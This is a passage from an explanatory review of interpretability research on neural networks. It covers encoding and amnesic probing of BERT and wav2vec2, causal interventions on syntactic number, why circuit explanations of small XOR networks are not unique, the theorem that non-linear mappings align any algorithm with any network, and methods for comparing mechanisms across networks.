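Shen, Bentum and colleagues (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026) reverse the usual direction of probing with an "encoding probe", which predicts the activations from properties such as parts of speech and word meanings. To measure how much one set of properties contributes beyond the others, they refit the probe without that set and calculate the increase in unexplained variation in the activations.

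A property can be easy to decode and still account for very little of the variation in a network's activations. Suppose a network has two units. The first holds 10w, where w describes a word's meaning, and the second holds g, the word's grammatical number. Each of w and g is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. An ordinary probe decodes g perfectly from the second unit. But the first unit has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so removing g from the encoding probe leaves only 1/101 of the total variance unexplained, about 1 per cent.

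Shen and colleagues found a real case in wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech. After they trained it further to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers. Yet removing the phonetic properties from the encoding probe made almost no difference in those layers, because nearly all the variation came from the speaker's identity.

In BERT, syntactic properties and fixed word vectors each made a separate contribution, though that of the word vectors was larger. This is evidence against the idea that syntax is decodable only because each word tends to have the same part of speech. Shen and colleagues note that the method is still observational. In the two-unit example, the network's choice of verb might depend entirely on the second unit. Grammatical number would then account for 1 per cent of the variation in the activations but all of the variation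 in the verbs.

### Removing what the probe found

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned probing into a test of whether a network uses a property. If the network needs the property for a task, removing it from the activations should make the network worse at that task.

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), begins by training a linear probe. If θ is the list of the probe's weights and **h** the activations, the method replaces **h** with

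**h** − (θ · **h** / ‖θ‖²) θ.

This removes the part of **h** that lies along θ. For example, if θ = (0.6, 0.8) and **h** = (5, 0), then θ · **h** = 3 and the new activations are (3.2, −2.4). The probe's weighted sum is now 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, as it would be for any starting **h**. A new probe may still predict the property from another direction, so the method repeats these steps until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

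The researchers applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
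| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could find where phrases began and ended, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected predictions, though six cases are too few to establish much.

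In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than the random control did. Removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. A network may therefore use a property in one layer while a probe can still read it in later layers that no longer use it.

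Removing information about broad part of speech mainly affected predictions of grammatical words. BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word fell from 82 to 17 per cent for determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

Predicting words is a broad task, so Lasri and colleagues applied the same method to subject–verb agreement, which requires grammatical number. They concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, and that the information passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. They also found that BERT uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs, even though a single linear probe trained on both could decode number almost perfectly. The probe's success might have suggested that BERT uses one shared encoding.

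### Collateral damage

Removing one property can damage others. In the example above, the method changed the first activation from 5 to 3.2, so anything else that depended on that activation changed too. The damage can be severe when the method removes hundreds of directions. This version of BERT has only 768 activations per word, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind.

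*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activations of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property with each method, then after removing the same number of random directions instead.

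| Property | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic link | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases. For syntactic links, the control removed 779 random directions from a list of 768 activations. That is enough to erase the whole list, so a comparison with this control can't show whether BERT uses syntactic links.

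Both newer methods passed the control, which supports the original claim that BERT uses these properties. But the effects were much smaller: removing syntactic links reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 85 for INLP. The true size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The control is also easier to pass with the newer methods, because removing 12 to 45 random directions out of 768 has almost no effect.

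As a second check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels after removing the property. Accuracy on syntactic links then rose to about 97 per cent with either of the newer methods and to 87 per cent with INLP. This suggests that INLP had removed more than the intended property. But 97 per cent is higher than BERT's original accuracy, so the labels also gave it extra help, which could have hidden some unintended damage from the newer methods.

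Instead of removing a property, an intervention can replace it with the opposite value. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They tried to change the number of "boy" without changing the number of "keys". Separate probes measured completeness, or how fully the intended change took place, and selectivity, or how little the other noun's number changed. Reliability combines the two:

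reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

These are the results for some of the methods in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Type of change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

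AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activations to the other side of the boundary between singular and plural. BERT normally predicted the right verb 98.6 per cent of the time, but after AlterRep it predicted the wrong one nearly every time. This is clear evidence that number affects the verb. The evidence comes from the last layer, just before the output, where the verb's own number has to be represented, so it is little help in explaining how BERT identifies the subject.

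No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear replacement worked best in layers 1 to 9 and linear replacement in layers 10 to 12. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that nonlinear methods offer fewer theoretical guarantees against unintended side effects.

Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores so badly because a singular noun has a plural counterpart but no English noun lacks number, so removal produces activations that match no real sentence. The probes that measured completeness were not trained on such activations and may have misjudged them. These checks also depend on probes, so they share some of the uncertainty they are supposed to resolve. The interchange interventions described in the section on the causal view partly avoid this problem because they take their activations from real sentences.

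### How much of the research tests use

Most research on syntax in transformers has not tested whether the models use syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025, and only 19 per cent used interventions. Probing studies of BERT and similar models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique by Yonatan Belinkov, though the review cannot show that the critique caused the fall.

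The review classed 140 articles as mechanistic because they examined a model's internal workings, and 79 per cent of these reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Many of the 140 relied on behavioural tests or probes, the two most common methods, and did not intervene on the model, so the 79 per cent figure does not measure how often a model was shown to use that knowledge.

Graichen and colleagues also found that probing studies succeeded about equally often on all kinds of syntax, but the models' behaviour varied from one kind to another. On BLiMP, median accuracy was above 85 per cent for every type of agreement but below 75 per cent for quantifiers and for binding, which governs what words like "herself" can refer to. They take this as further evidence that a successful probe does not measure how well a model uses syntax. The comparison is rough because it records only whether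 each study reported success, so a probe that barely worked could count the same as one that was nearly perfect.

The evidence also comes mostly from a few cases. English was the only language studied in 69 per cent of the articles. Few mechanistic studies covered binding, negation or ellipsis, so there is little evidence on whether models use the syntax that probes can decode in those constructions.

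## Whether an opened network has only one explanation

With full access to a network, we can answer some questions that we can't answer from its behaviour alone, such as whether a network that adds three digits starts with x + y or with y + z, but more than one explanation may still fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

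### Two ways to compute XOR

Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), the black-or-star problem from the section on the formal view. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to build it from simpler logic gates is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A".

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
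| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network can contain both constructions. Suppose it has four hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, A + B), h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), h₃ = max(0, A − B), h₄ = max(0, B − A),

and answers 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is above 0.5. If we delete h₃ and h₄, the other two units still give the right answer on all four inputs, and they follow the first construction: h₁ is positive when A or B is 1, and h₂ is positive when both are. If we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, the remaining units also give the right answer, but they follow the second construction. A researcher looking for a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour could find either pair and come away with a different algorithm. In total, six of the 15 possible sets of hidden units reproduce XOR.

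### An exhaustive search

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two directions.

In the first search, the researchers found circuits and then looked for algorithms that could explain them. They ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, by choosing a cut-off that turns its activations into 0s and 1s. In the four-unit example, h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2, so a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. An interpretation was valid if the gates' values matched the units' activations at every step. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

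The second search went from algorithms to circuits. The researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for units that responded to swaps as the algorithms' variables should. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100 per cent, and the researchers found 159 perfect mappings between their variables and the network's units.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates, because this experiment included only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

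Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as we would expect from the contravariance principle, but the number did not fall significantly further beyond four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which have three units each and lead to a single output, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

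### How different the explanations are

The circuits disagree less than these totals suggest, because many of them overlap. In the four-unit example, four of the six circuits that work are one of the two pairs plus extra units.

Some of the algorithms are also nearly identical. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every formula that passed the swap test, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". These two are logically equivalent, and their mappings use the same units with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. Whether they count as two explanations depends on why one is asking, as Blass and colleagues say of algorithms.

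Other interpretations differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, "A and B" cannot be 1 while "A or B" is 0, so the last step of the first construction could be "the OR gate is 1 and the AND gate is 0" or "the two gates differ", and no input would distinguish them. A swap can distinguish them by combining values from different inputs. If we keep only h₁ and h₂ and take h₁ from the input (0, 0) and h₂ from (1, 1), the sum is 0 − 2 = −2 and the answer is 0. This rules out "the two gates differ", which would give 1. The search for circuit interpretations did not use swaps, so it counted each such pair as two interpretations.

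Some real ambiguity remains after these deductions. In the second XOR network, the search could place "A or B" in either of two units, and both placements passed every swap. The experiments therefore show that the standard tests can accept incompatible explanations, though not that a network with seven units has 45,000 mechanisms.

### An algorithm for every network

Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to whole units. DAS also allows a variable to lie along a direction, and the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible recoding of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

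- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network always gives the right answer.

The proof numbers the inputs, then recodes a layer's activations as a list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the input. Any variable of any algorithm can then be assigned to a number in the list, because the input determines the variable's value.

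Next, suppose we swap one place in the list from input 7 into input 3. That place now identifies input 7 and the others identify input 3, a combination that no input produces. The recoding may turn this combination back into any activations we like, so we choose activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. We can do the same for every other swap without using any activations twice, because there are infinitely more possible activations than inputs in the list. The IIA is therefore 100 per cent.

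The recoding works like a lookup table of the right answers. By this standard, a large enough network that sorts lists would implement both mergesort and quicksort, no matter how it actually sorts them.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some language models cannot produce certain tokens whatever their activations, but this seems to be rare.

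### High scores on untrained networks

By the theorem, a suitable mapping exists, but finding it could be practically impossible. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as mappings. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on the task Makelov and colleagues had used, in which the model must name the person who receives something.

IIA was close to 100 per cent at every model size, even when the language model had random weights. The two smallest models failed to learn the task after full training, but the mappings could still align them with an algorithm for it. A network that can't do a task can't contain a working algorithm for it, so the mapping must have supplied what was missing. In a much smaller network with random weights, which had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike in the same way, the most complex mapping reached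 an IIA of over 80 per cent.

IIA for one algorithm on the second task stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of mapping, probably because the mappings were not powerful enough. On the first task, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the mapping had partly memorised the training names.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as a routine check. The title alludes to a brain-scanning experiment that appeared to find activity in a dead fish. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

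p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

If three of 99 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/100, or 0.04. If all of them do, p is 1 and the score gives no evidence about what training produced. Sutter and colleagues' most complex mappings would fail this test on the Pythia models. But the test can only reject explanations that a method would produce for almost any network. Both halves of the four-unit network could pass it, since few random networks compute XOR.

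The comparison also has to suit the claim. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from other questions hardly changed anything, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. So the model needs those units, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

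### Allowing only linear mappings

One way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear mappings, as DAS does. Some evidence supports this restriction. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, IIA with linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's task performance. Geiger and colleagues say that linear methods have found variables in language models on many tasks, and that they themselves know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

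However, most of the searches behind that evidence used linear methods, which would miss a non-linear variable. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that do store information non-linearly, with each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. The evidence therefore only partly supports the restriction, which is also made for convenience.

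Allowing only linear mappings still leaves more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations even under a stricter rule, which assigns each variable to whole units. Linear mappings can also find variables that the network does not have, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a model that chooses between "is" and "are".

Suppose one unit is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman" but has no effect on the output. Another is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines the verb. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). Replacing the first sentence's component along the direction halfway between the two units with the second sentence's adds (3, 3) to the first sentence's values. They become (0, 2), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The subject's gender therefore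 seems to control the verb's number, although the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

This resembles Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway, except that the second unit is active in normal use and carries a different property. The researchers found such "parasite features" in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using DAS with linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. The researchers include Boguraev and Mahowald, who had used DAS to study filler–gap constructions.

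### Preferring simpler mappings

Another response is to allow any mapping but penalise complex ones. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer mapping reached near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, whereas mappings with one or two layers did so only later. A graph of IIA against mapping complexity would therefore show a difference between the trained and untrained models that the highest score alone does not.

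Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. They point out that the debate about probes never settled the same question. Voita and Titov's description length measures both in bits, but the number of bits depends on the code the researcher chooses for the probe, and the same would be true of a mapping.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not always leave only one either. In the four-unit network, h₁ and h₂ have as many connections as h₃ and h₄. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected merely because it involves one more unit.

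### Accounting for what an explanation leaves out

Both explanations of the four-unit network ignore half of it. On the input (0, 1), the first explanation predicts that replacing h₁'s value with its value on (0, 0) will change the answer to 0, because "A or B" is now 0. But h₄ still contributes 1 in the full network, so the answer remains 1. The second explanation fails in a similar way. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to show why the parts they left out do not matter, and neither explanation could meet that requirement.

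An explanation that covers all four units does better. If we treat each pair as one variable, the network computes XOR twice and answers 1 if either result is 1. This explanation passes every test that swaps a whole pair. Requiring full coverage has the clearest justification of all the restrictions, since the units otherwise left out demonstrably affect the result. But it resolves the conflict here with a coarser explanation, which leaves open how each pair computes XOR. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point about the general definition that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is.

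Yavuz found redundancy in pretrained language models too. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", and tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units this way.

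| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 units | Flipped by each of two subsets with no units in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Replacing 12 random units never flipped an answer. A researcher who found only one of two such subsets might conclude that the model stored "Simba" there.

However, these subsets don't necessarily represent different algorithms. The units' effects roughly added up, so when all 12 together push the model much further than necessary, a few of them may be enough. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 answers that were initially less certain and 4 of the 13 that were more certain. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

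### Whether a second search finds the same circuit

Even if a network had only one correct circuit, researchers might not find it consistently. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines a widely used family of methods that give each connection an importance score, average the scores over a set of examples and keep the connections above a cut-off. The scores vary between inputs even when researchers calculate them exactly, and the cut-off magnifies small differences. If the cut-off is 0.100 and two connections score 0.101 and 0.099, a slightly different set of examples could reverse which one belongs to the circuit. The paper suggests that a stable core might emerge if researchers gave more weight to the most important connections.

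Better methods help with this. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method whose circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as those of an established method, on tasks including subject–verb agreement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that small changes to the examples will not alter the circuit.

Some of the variation comes from the network itself. *Demystifying Variance* found that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites similar results for the task of naming the recipient. A researcher who pooled the templates would average over several circuits.

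A stable circuit may also be uninformative. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are consistent across examples of a task, but the circuits for unrelated tasks are mostly the same feedforward layers. Circuits made of single units are specific to a task but vary between examples.

Stability does not imply uniqueness either. A search of the four-unit network that always tried deleting h₃ and h₄ first would return h₁ and h₂ every time, even though h₃ and h₄ would work just as well.

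### What a good explanation has to predict

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each one helps researchers predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues used a version of this argument in their 2024 defence of DAS.

This standard can be stricter than it sounds. Each half-explanation of the four-unit network makes a false prediction about swaps in the full network, so a pragmatist who cares about swaps would reject both. The two equivalent formulas for XOR make all the same predictions, so a pragmatist can keep both. Whether an explanation passes depends on which predictions matter, so researchers have to specify them.

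Geiger and colleagues accept that, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies, a network in a minimal sense "implements" every algorithm for its task, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well.

Their example starts from the four-input circuit in the section on the causal view, which checks whether each pair of inputs matches and then compares the two results. A second circuit stores whether the first two inputs match, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs without checking the last two separately. The last two match exactly when the stored value and the final answer agree, so a reversible recoding turns the second circuit into the first. But to imitate a change to "the first two match" in the first circuit, we would have to replace the rule the second uses to compute its final answer, because changing one stored value isn't enough.

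According to Geiger and colleagues, the second circuit offers no guide to new cases. Someone who understands "same" and "different" as the first circuit does should cope when the inputs change from shapes to arrows. Similarly, a good explanation of a network should predict its answers on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation, and perhaps its behaviour after further training. They cite 2025 experiments by Huang and others, in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

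Researchers can check this requirement directly, which is harder with a general preference for linear or simple mappings. The mappings that failed on new names do not meet it. The ideal mapping in the theorem would, because it has an entry for every possible input, but building it would require already knowing what the network does with all of them. Two explanations could also generalise equally well, so the requirement does not guarantee a single one. Geiger and colleagues expect the right class of mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

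### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that separately learned to track parity with 100 per cent accuracy. In each network, the study tested every set of hidden units to find the smallest whose activations, when swapped, changed the output as predicted more than 90 per cent of the time. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one. The networks may still use the same algorithm despite these different sizes, because one algorithm can occupy two units or four.

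In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They compare whole families of networks because of Méloux and colleagues' results. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. It then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. Similarity is measured by how well a linear function converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is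 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of naming the recipient, the averages were 0.73 or higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them. This difference agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

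Using the method requires knowing which parts of a network can be safely altered. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier circuit studies, so any errors in those circuits carry over. In the sorting and counting test, the 100 networks for each algorithm were variants of one handwritten transformer, and networks that had learned the same algorithm independently might be less alike.

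The comparison also depends on which mappings are allowed, because Sun and Toneva's theorems relate congruity to interpretations under a chosen class of mappings. If that class includes every possible mapping, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies again, and a network that sorts also qualifies as implementing the counting algorithm.
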